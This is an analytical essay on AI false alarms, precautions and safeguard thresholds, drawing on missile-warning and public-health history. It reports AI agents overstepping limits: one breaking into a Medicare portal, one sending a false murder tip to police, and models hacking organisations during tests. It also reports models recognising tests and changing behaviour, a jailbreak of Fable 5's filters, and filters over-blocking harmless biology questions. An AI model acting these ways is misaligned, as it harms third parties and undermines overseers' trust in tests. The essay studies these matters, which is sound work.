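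Pacala and colleagues also expected that there would always be sceptics, because the people who pay for a clean-up are often not the ones who benefit from it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, later published *Environmental Scientists Must Stop Crying Wolf*, which called their approach very bad for science and society. It compared them to a character in a C. S. Lewis novel whose research institute requires him to lie. That complaint would be fair only against scientists who exaggerate the risk.

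It can take a long time to find out which alarms were false. The sociologist Allan Mazur had 30 to 50 years of hindsight when he sorted 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about subjects such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills. The oldest of the AI decisions below dates from 2019.

### Precautions before proof

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the largest version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution kept the full model from outside researchers for nine months, although two recent graduates had roughly reproduced it by August.

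This is about as close to a clear false alarm as the field has, because the public eventually got the model and little harm followed. But OpenAI had said at the start that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and going nine months without a model that had few commercial uses was a small loss. Many false alarms with losses that small would be worth accepting for one alarm that proved true.

The next precaution is harder to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, including filters to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*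 that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it couldn't rule out that a model might help a novice terrorist.

Anthropic's threshold, "can't rule it out", doesn't specify a probability. If it means at least 5%, the company was prepared to accept up to 19 false alarms for each true one at the margin. That ratio is reasonable for a safeguard but would be reckless for a halt. Anthropic's response was a safeguard. It required some extra computing, which the company called moderate, blocked a few requests from people with legitimate questions, and involved security work that the company would probably have needed soon anyway.

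It is unclear whether the 2025 alarm about Opus 4 was false. Anthropic has not shown that the model could have helped a novice build a weapon, and because the filters withheld that help, events were unlikely to settle the question. By August 2026, however, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious user significant help. By the company's own account, the 2025 alarm was at worst about a year early. Early alarms should be counted separately from false ones, because what people build in response to them may still be there when the danger arrives. Fable 5's filters, for example, extend the earlier ones.

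OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. The agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both applied much the same rule to similarly capable models.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In early November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic nevertheless decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputed that decision. Anthropic raised an alarm in an amended securities filing on 10 November. It said that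 it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

Announcing this placed little burden on Anthropic, since the burden comes from whatever precautions follow. Nobody can call the alarm false yet, but it has the merit of being testable. If research at Anthropic is going no faster in two years, the company's expectation was wrong. An alarm based on expectation leaves more time to prepare than one raised only once a dangerous model exists, but it also has a lower d′, because a forecast about a future model is weaker evidence than a test of a finished one. Companies that want earlier alarms should therefore expect more of them to be false.

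### Six weeks, and nineteen days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a more expensive precaution in an essay. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

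Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The setback is small because other research continues while the training run waits.

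By that measure Anthropic gave up six weeks to gain three days. But the aim was to get security and alignment work done before training began, and if that work makes the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. If the delay counts as a 100-unit loss on the ladder above and averts a tenth of the 10,000-unit loss, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 10%. If it averts only a hundredth, it breaks even only when disaster is certain. The forecasters estimated only the effect on timing, and outsiders have almost no evidence about the security and alignment benefits.

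A shorter precaution may do more. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

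Calling the six-week delay a false alarm makes little sense, because Anthropic did not say that anything was wrong. The delay was unnecessary only if the old level of security and alignment would have been enough, and the company chose not to find out. The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a gap between training runs. If so, the delay is weak evidence of how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety.

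None of this would halt AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both men think the danger is serious, so their dispute is mostly about what a halt would prevent. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Amodei seems to expect that careful choices within the United States can achieve most of that reduction.

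Another commenter on the same post, Roger Dearnaley, worked through the arithmetic for a laboratory considering whether to stop alone. Suppose it thinks that things will go well 80% of the time if it leads and 60% if a rival does. Stopping then raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Because halting alone increases the danger, there is no probability of danger at which it breaks even. An agreed halt might have a break-even probability of 40%, or 4%, but that figure doesn't apply to a halt by one company. The weak point in this reasoning is that every laboratory can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

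In June 2026 the United States government ordered something close to a halt, though on a small scale. It barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the order after 19 days, once Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

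The weakness was real, so this was not simply a false alarm. It is less clear whether it was dangerous enough to justify taking two models away from every customer. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge. A safeguard eventually replaced the halt, with much less disruption. That doesn't make the halt a mistake, because a government can impose one in an evening, while a good filter takes weeks to build. A halt that is easy to lift does far less harm than the one in the table, and its break-even probability is correspondingly lower.

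### Filters that stop harmless requests

Misuse filters are literally detectors, and engineers set their thresholds. In Fable 5, small AI systems check for signs of misuse, and when one triggers, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at the June launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, so a biology student got a false alarm for nearly every question about the subject.

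Anthropic sets its filters to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in one independent test, Fable 5's score on a set of harmless graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th, apparently because the safeguards intervened.

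By August Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, and the number of blocked biology requests fell by about 85%. If the new filter still stops everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier alarms were false. If the earlier threshold was right, a miss was then at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. As with the willow tits, this is only a lower limit. Anthropic published no figures for misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a higher d′ and how much from a less cautious threshold.

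The share of false alarms depends on what the filter is supposed to detect. It flags risky subjects because it can't detect intentions. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a filter working as designed can stop a vaccine researcher's question even though there is no weapon and no danger. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. If only questions from people with harmful aims count as true alarms, the share of false ones must be far above 85%.

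A filter might still be worth using even if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose a needless block costs a user $1, and stopping a request from someone building a weapon prevents $1 million of expected harm. The filter should then stop any request with at least a one-in-a-million chance of coming from such a person. If one biology request in 100,000 comes from such a person, stopping all of them costs users about $100,000 for every $1 million of harm prevented, although 99.999% of the alarms are false. A better filter that let 85% of the harmless requests through and still caught the dangerous one would save users $85,000. But if the average block costs $20, because some of these users are trying to develop drugs, stopping all the biology requests costs $2 million for every $1 million of harm prevented.

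Anthropic says that the alternative to a very broad filter was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months, so it accepted many false alarms to avoid that delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that by the end of November the company had instead paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

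Filters can also use evidence about the person who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. In the example where each block costs $1, if only one vetted request in 10 million comes from someone dangerous, the filter should let vetted biologists through and keep blocking everyone else. The threshold is the same for both groups, but the outcomes differ because a smaller share of vetted requests comes from dangerous people.

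A filter doesn't work well if users don't know it has stopped them, because they can't report a false alarm they can't see. The company then loses its best source of information about where the threshold is wrong. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against using it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic soon made them visible, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

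### Who predicted what

Have people who warn about AI already raised too many false alarms? *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, argues that technology executives have announced one imminent disaster after another, that none has happened, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. Unlike many who make this complaint, Jones thinks some of the dangers are real.

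But most of the failed predictions that Jones names were promises rather than warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg said we would soon live and work in the metaverse, and Elon Musk said a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These predictions are good evidence that technology executives forecast badly, but not that they forecast too much danger.

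The best-known warnings are harder to fault because they predicted little. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither gave a date or said that existing models would cause a disaster. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that his forecast was too early until 2043.

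Attaching a small probability to a warning does little to make it testable. Jones quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as giving a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. If those ten years pass safely, that outcome will have been only about 1.1 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 0% as under Hubinger's. Events have not refuted the main warnings, but they could hardly have done so. People who give small probabilities and no dates can't be shown to have raised a false alarm, but they also can't build up a record that would persuade a sceptic.

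Some proposals look too cautious in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed that models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations undergo outside audits and be withdrawn if their developers couldn't prove them trustworthy. At least one model that anyone could download had already passed that threshold, and such models have since become widespread without a catastrophe. Although the proposal wasn't a prediction, it set a needlessly low threshold for expensive rules, which is the mistake the ladder is meant to prevent.

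People have also underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Jones wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. About a month later, METR estimated that research at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. People still direct that research, so the estimate falls well short of showing that AI can improve itself unaided, but it is still evidence of recursive self-improvement. Being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't make someone wrong about the danger, but a person who expected these abilities to take decades should be less confident that there is plenty of time for precautions.

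In September 2026 Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). That means between March and September 2027, but the warning will still be hard to score. If nothing happens, Amodei can credit the safeguards, or say that a swarm could have done it and didn't. He could fix both problems by giving separate probabilities with and without the safeguards, and by naming a test of ability that researchers could run on a sealed network.

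### Incidents that came to light late

Most of the argument about crying wolf concerns false alarms, but in 2026 there was more evidence about the opposite error, in which something goes wrong and no alarm sounds. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police later objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

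Some of that delay may have come from a lack of candour in reporting rather than from slow detection. This makes little difference to the people affected, since an alarm that reaches them after two or three months is a miss.

Late discovery also means that a month without reported incidents is poor evidence of safety. If an agent somewhere misbehaves once a week and each case takes ten weeks to come to light, about ten cases are hidden at any moment. A lower alarm threshold doesn't necessarily help, because it only catches misbehavior that a monitor already checks but doesn't flag. If nothing monitors what an agent does on a police website, the agent can submit a tip there undetected, even with a threshold of zero.

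Such small incidents are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe by themselves, because we would expect some sloppy and overreaching behaviour from millions of busy agents whether or not AI is heading for disaster. If incidents like these were 95% likely when a serious loss of control is coming and 60% likely when it isn't, someone who began with a 5% estimate of a serious loss of control should move to about 8%. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, when their models hacked other organisations during tests, deserve more weight than a spam tip, but ABC7 notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in those cases.

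The incidents are better evidence about detection. A catastrophe in progress would be much easier to notice than a false tip, but by then it might be too late, and its early stages could look just as trivial. An AI that was trying to hide would be even harder to notice. So a company that took two months to find a harmless mistake has some reason to doubt that it would find a harmful plan in time. This supports spending on inexpensive measures, such as better monitoring and prompt reporting, much more than it supports a halt.

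Whether to raise a public alarm over something so small is a separate decision. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, an online discussion, describes a village that has spotted a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If the shepherds cry "wolf", the villagers will expect a large one and may not come next time. If the shepherds keep quiet, they may find it easier to ignore a wolf the size of a corgi, and then one the size of a sheepdog. One commenter suggested shouting something true, such as "let's prepare for a real wolf". For the Philadelphia incident, that would mean saying that nobody was harmed, the model invented a tip about a murder, and two months passed before the police heard of it.

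Anthropic responded to that and similar incidents by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat, but it makes the tests less like real use, so Anthropic may learn less from them about how a model behaves online. Companies could also measure their misses directly by planting harmless incidents in their own systems without telling the monitoring team, then timing how long the team takes to notice.

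## Where the comparison with smoke detectors fails

A smoke detector is a good model for alarms about AI only if four premises are true: a false alarm does little harm; a miss does great but finite harm; somebody knows the harms and the cues well enough to set the detector; and people who hear the alarm can respond effectively. The remedy depends on which premise is false.

| Premise | In a house | Remedy if it is false |
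|---|---|---|
| A false alarm does little harm | Burnt toast means a minute of noise | Fewer alarms that trigger harmful responses |
| A miss does finite harm | A fire destroys one building | A limit that doesn't depend on the size of the loss |
| Somebody knows the harms and the cues | Engineers burn furniture in test rooms | Better detection |
| The response works | People walk outside | A better response, and earlier alarms to allow time for it |

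### When the precaution does harm

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one of them died. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Hansen and Tickner, describes what followed. Every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The disease struck one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

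The programme cost federal and local agencies about $124 million, and compensation and legal fees probably added another $100 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented the whole of such a loss, the programme would break even if the probability of an epidemic was about 6%. But the programme reached only a fifth of the population. If it would have prevented only a fifth of the loss, the break-even probability was 29%.

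Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. A better criticism is that Ford treated two decisions as one. Injecting the vaccine needed stronger evidence than making it, because injecting it put people at risk rather than money. One government adviser suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought this would be too slow, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

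Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. The four were swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and extra planting of maize in case a crop disease came back. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's criteria keep the count low. A case counts as a false alarm only if regulators took action and later evidence supports at least 67% confidence that there was no risk. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, and the evidence on about another third is still unsettled. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, there would be some 33 false alarms instead of four. The criteria also exclude alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, although that claim led many British parents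 to refuse the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner leave out the long halt in building American nuclear power plants as well, partly because no law imposed it and partly because high costs and radioactive waste also deterred builders. Critics say the halt left the country dependent on fossil fuels. If they are even partly right, the halt may have done more harm than the four listed cases together.

In other ways, the criteria are too loose. The crop disease returned in 1971 but did less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. And if swine flu had a 10% chance of causing an epidemic, the lack of one doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

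The sample is a bigger problem. The 88 cases came mostly from lists that critics of regulation had compiled, so the review shows that those critics were usually wrong or premature, but it can't show what share of all precautions are needless. A tiny share would suggest that regulators wait too long, because a well-set detector for rare and terrible dangers produces many false alarms.

Of the four cases, food irradiation most resembles a delay to AI. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they approved no new uses until the early 1980s. Later reviews found the food safe to eat, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs. Hansen and Tickner point out that the delay had little effect on consumers because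 better hygiene could provide much of the same benefit. Similarly, holding back one AI model does little harm while a slightly older one can do most of the same tasks. Halting all progress would do more harm, because there would be no substitute for a drug that only a stronger model would have found.

### False alarms about missiles

Acting on a false alarm can cause the catastrophe that the alarm was meant to guard against. An officer who fully believed a false report of a nuclear attack, and had the authority to respond, would start a nuclear war.

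American officers nevertheless dealt with possible warnings every day. After two scares in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 3,850 first-stage conferences in the eighteen months through that June, or about seven a day. Most were routine, but officers called 147 of them to assess a possible threat to North America. Four alarms went on to a second stage, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the third, which brings in the president.

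The four alarms had very different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. A call at four in the morning woke Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, who wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 9 November software simulating a Soviet attack fed into the live displays. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles during training, and the path of one looked threatening. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing zeros with 2s in messages giving the number of incoming missiles.

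The officers responded in steps. In November ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In June bomber crews started their engines. Such steps do little harm, so a low threshold for taking them makes sense. The warning system has two independent kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile itself. Neither showed an attack, so the officers went no further.

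Launching missiles requires a much higher threshold than sounding a smoke alarm. Suppose that starting a nuclear war over a false alarm would do 100 units of harm. If the attack is real, most of the harm will happen whatever the commander does, and waiting for the first explosions might add 5 units by letting the enemy destroy some missiles on the ground. The break-even probability for launching early is then 100/105, or about 95%.

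Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, was much less sure than that. His computers reported five American missiles and rated the warning's reliability as "highest", but in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he puts the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He reported a malfunction, partly because radar operators had seen nothing. According to Physics Today, he also reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

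The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. At least three levels of command stood above his, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Soviet planners required near certainty of an attack before launching, but they kept the threshold for an internal alarm low.

Even the milder steps carry some danger, because the other side can see them. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a Pentagon official could give no assurance that they wouldn't.

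The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarm could have gone much worse during a crisis. To see why using Bayes' rule, suppose a display is 100 times as likely to show an attack when there is one as when there isn't. If officers had thought the chance of an attack that night was one in a million, the display would raise it to only one in 10,000, but if a crisis had already led them to put it at 1%, the display would raise it to 50%.

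Adding a second kind of sensor helps far more than changing the threshold. Suppose that two independent sensors each catch 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm that sounds only when both are triggered still catches 98% of attacks, but it gives a false alarm on one night in a million.

### False alarms about a rival's AI

A government that fears a rival's AI may have no second sensor to confirm an alarm. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate them through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

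AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could make either error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project, mistake the project for a dash to superintelligence, sabotage it, and provoke retaliation. Or it might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and unusually cheap model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop a project.

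Governments would probably have more time to decide than Petrov did, since training a model takes months. But a state that waits too long to stop a rival's superintelligence might never get another chance, whereas a commander who waits out a missile alarm can still retaliate. Both errors could therefore be catastrophic. If each does 100 units of harm, the break-even probability is 50%, and only better evidence can make both errors less likely. For a state that initially puts the chance of a dangerous project at 50%, the average loss at the best threshold is 31 units with a d′ of 1, 16 with a d′ of 2 and 7 with a d′ of 3.

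Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself could provoke a similar response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and they hope measures can be taken to stabilise the situation. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that deterrence and racing both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't say which raises it more.

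So the danger of a false alarm is a reason to demand very strong evidence before sabotage, but weak evidence can still justify milder responses. A state that notices unexplained chip purchases can ask about them, send inspectors if its rival agrees, or improve its own defences, even if such suspicions quite often turn out to be wrong.

### When the loss has no limit

Nesse's comparison with Pascal's Wager fails in one important way. Pascal was weighing an infinite reward, but an impala can lose only its life and the offspring it would have had, so some noises will always be too faint to be worth running from. The table shows how a detector changes as the harm from a miss grows, assuming that danger is present in one case in 1,000 and d′ is 2.

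| Extra cost of a miss ÷ extra cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 56% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | All but about 2 in a billion |

In the last row, the detector goes off nearly every time, so we learn almost nothing from its alarms. If the loss were infinite, there would be no threshold.

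*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives a medical example. A patient who will otherwise die within weeks can have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the long life has infinite value, the patient should accept the operation however small the chance of success. But in ordinary arithmetic a millionth of infinity is still infinity, so the patient would have no reason to prefer a surgeon who succeeds nine times in ten to one who succeeds once in a million. The paper endorses the economist Robert Aumann's argument that no outcome should have unlimited value.

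An enormous finite loss causes a similar problem. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens you with enormous harm unless you hand something over. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, the expected loss from refusing is still greater than the loss from complying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes how someone could use this trick to extort resources from an AI. People make the same argument when they warn that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies any sacrifice.

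One reply is to put a dollar value on the loss. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A precaution that cost a year of the world's output, roughly $120 trillion, and removed the danger completely would break even if the probability of the disaster were 0.15%. That threshold is low but still rules out many alarms. The threshold falls much further if we also count everyone who might live in the future.

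A limited budget sets a threshold for which precautions to fund, even if we treat the loss from extinction as unlimited. Precautions against extinction add up, as do the parking spaces lost to fire hydrants in Nesse's example. If a hundred groups each warn of a different extinction risk and each want 2% of the world's output, we can't fund them all. It makes sense to start with the precautions that most reduce the total chance of extinction per dollar, and stop when the money runs out. The size of the loss doesn't affect this ranking because it is the same for every group.

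A threshold also returns when the precaution could itself lead to disaster. Pascal's critics objected that a different god might punish those who believed in his. Similarly, a halt to AI might let a more reckless country take the lead, or delay the tools that would have stopped a pandemic. Suppose that a halt would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3% but raise the chance of another, equally bad catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Setting aside its other drawbacks, the halt would be worthwhile, but it would stop being so if it raised the chance of the other catastrophe above 3%. Because the two catastrophes are equally bad, the result again depends on their probabilities and not on the size of the loss.

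A more technical reply is to give up the rule that produces the problem. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) examines a weaker rule, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. If we are very unsure how well the world will go, this rule agrees with expected value in many ordinary gambles, but it never requires choosing an option whose advantage depends on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff.

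Most warnings about AI don't depend on these arguments. A 5% risk is far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging, and people fasten seat belts against much smaller risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Setting a detector without a record

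Natural selection adjusted the body's defences over many encounters with danger, but those defences can go out of date. Nesse notes that a sweet taste makes the pancreas release insulin before any sugar reaches the blood, which helps the body prepare for it. An artificial sweetener causes the same release, and blood sugar falls when it shouldn't. Engineers can update smoke alarms faster than natural selection can update the body. When sofa makers switched to a foam that burns differently, engineers could burn some and rewrite the test for smoke alarms.

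Nobody can calculate d′ for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no hits or misses to count. That doesn't make the catastrophe unlikely. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, which some scholars discount because it is so hard to picture. They note that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

The missile warning system shows how people can build a detector for something unprecedented. Nobody has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, but parts of such an attack, such as missile launches, are common. Hart and Goldwater explain that operators of the warning satellites compare each new heat source with recorded signatures of Soviet launches. A missile fired in training burns like one fired in war, so those recordings are good evidence of what an attack would look like.

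AI developers can also test for the parts of a disaster, such as deceiving users or breaking out of a restricted computer. A missile can't tell when it is being tested, but Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems often can, and that they sometimes change their behaviour when they do. Suppose we think a model is 5% likely to be dangerous, and a harmless model would pass a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers our estimate to 0.3%. If it recognises the test often enough to pass half the time, our estimate falls only to 2.7%. Making tests harder to recognise would therefore improve detection more than making the pass mark stricter.

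Near misses are another substitute. In the missile records, about one possible threat in 37 went on to the second stage. If one in 37 of those had then reached the president, that would have happened about every 14 years. This estimate is fragile because the last check may be much stricter than the one before it, or much weaker under pressure.

Near misses are more useful for finding faults. Before June 1980, officers at the warning centre couldn't see what their computers were sending to other command posts. Afterwards the centre installed a display that showed them, and new instructions required the bombers' duty officer, in most cases, to check the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. But Sagan complains that officials tend to blame a 46-cent chip or a careless employee instead of the design of the whole system. AI companies could make the same mistake by attributing an incident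 to one badly configured test.

Tests on weaker models go out of date quickly because next year's AI may have abilities that this year's tests don't cover, whereas sofa foam will burn next year as it does now. Forecasts look further ahead, but they change a lot. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues say that many now expect this within a decade. A forecast that can shift so far in three years is a better basis for precautions that are easy to change than for permanent ones.

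Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that the threshold rule needs only estimates, not a record, and that poor estimates often justify more caution. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be 10 times or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The average is 505 times, so the break-even probability is 0.2%, close to what it would be if we were sure of the higher figure. But uncertainty about the harm of a false alarm raises the break-even probability. If a false alarm is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 100, the average is 50.5. With a miss still averaging 505 units, the break-even probability rises to 9%.

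### A response that needs rivals

A person who hears a smoke alarm can walk outside and be safe, whatever the neighbours do. Some responses to AI also work without anybody else's help. A hospital can repair a flaw in its software, and a government can store vaccines against an engineered virus. A worldwide halt is different because one determined developer could defeat it.

Suppose, as in the earlier ladder of responses, that a halt would do 2,000 units of harm and avert 5,000 if the danger is real, so that it breaks even when the probability of danger is 40%. Suppose also that the halt works only if five developers all comply, and that each has an independent 80% chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is then 33%, and the expected saving if the danger is real falls to about 1,640 units. If those who comply lose the 2,000 whether or not the others join them, the halt isn't worthwhile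 even when the danger is certain to be real.

A better agreement might help with that, but raising the alarm more often won't. If the halt begins only once all five have signed and inspectors have confirmed that they have stopped, little is lost when an attempt fails. The loss of 2,000 then occurs only when the halt also works, so the break-even probability returns to 40%. The inspections are essential because a developer who secretly carried on would gain the most from the others' restraint.

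Rivals may also have more reason to comply than this suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If every country believed that nobody could control such a system, they would see winning the race as no better than losing it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But for this to work, each government has to believe in the danger and believe that the others do too, which is difficult when rivals distrust one another's warnings.

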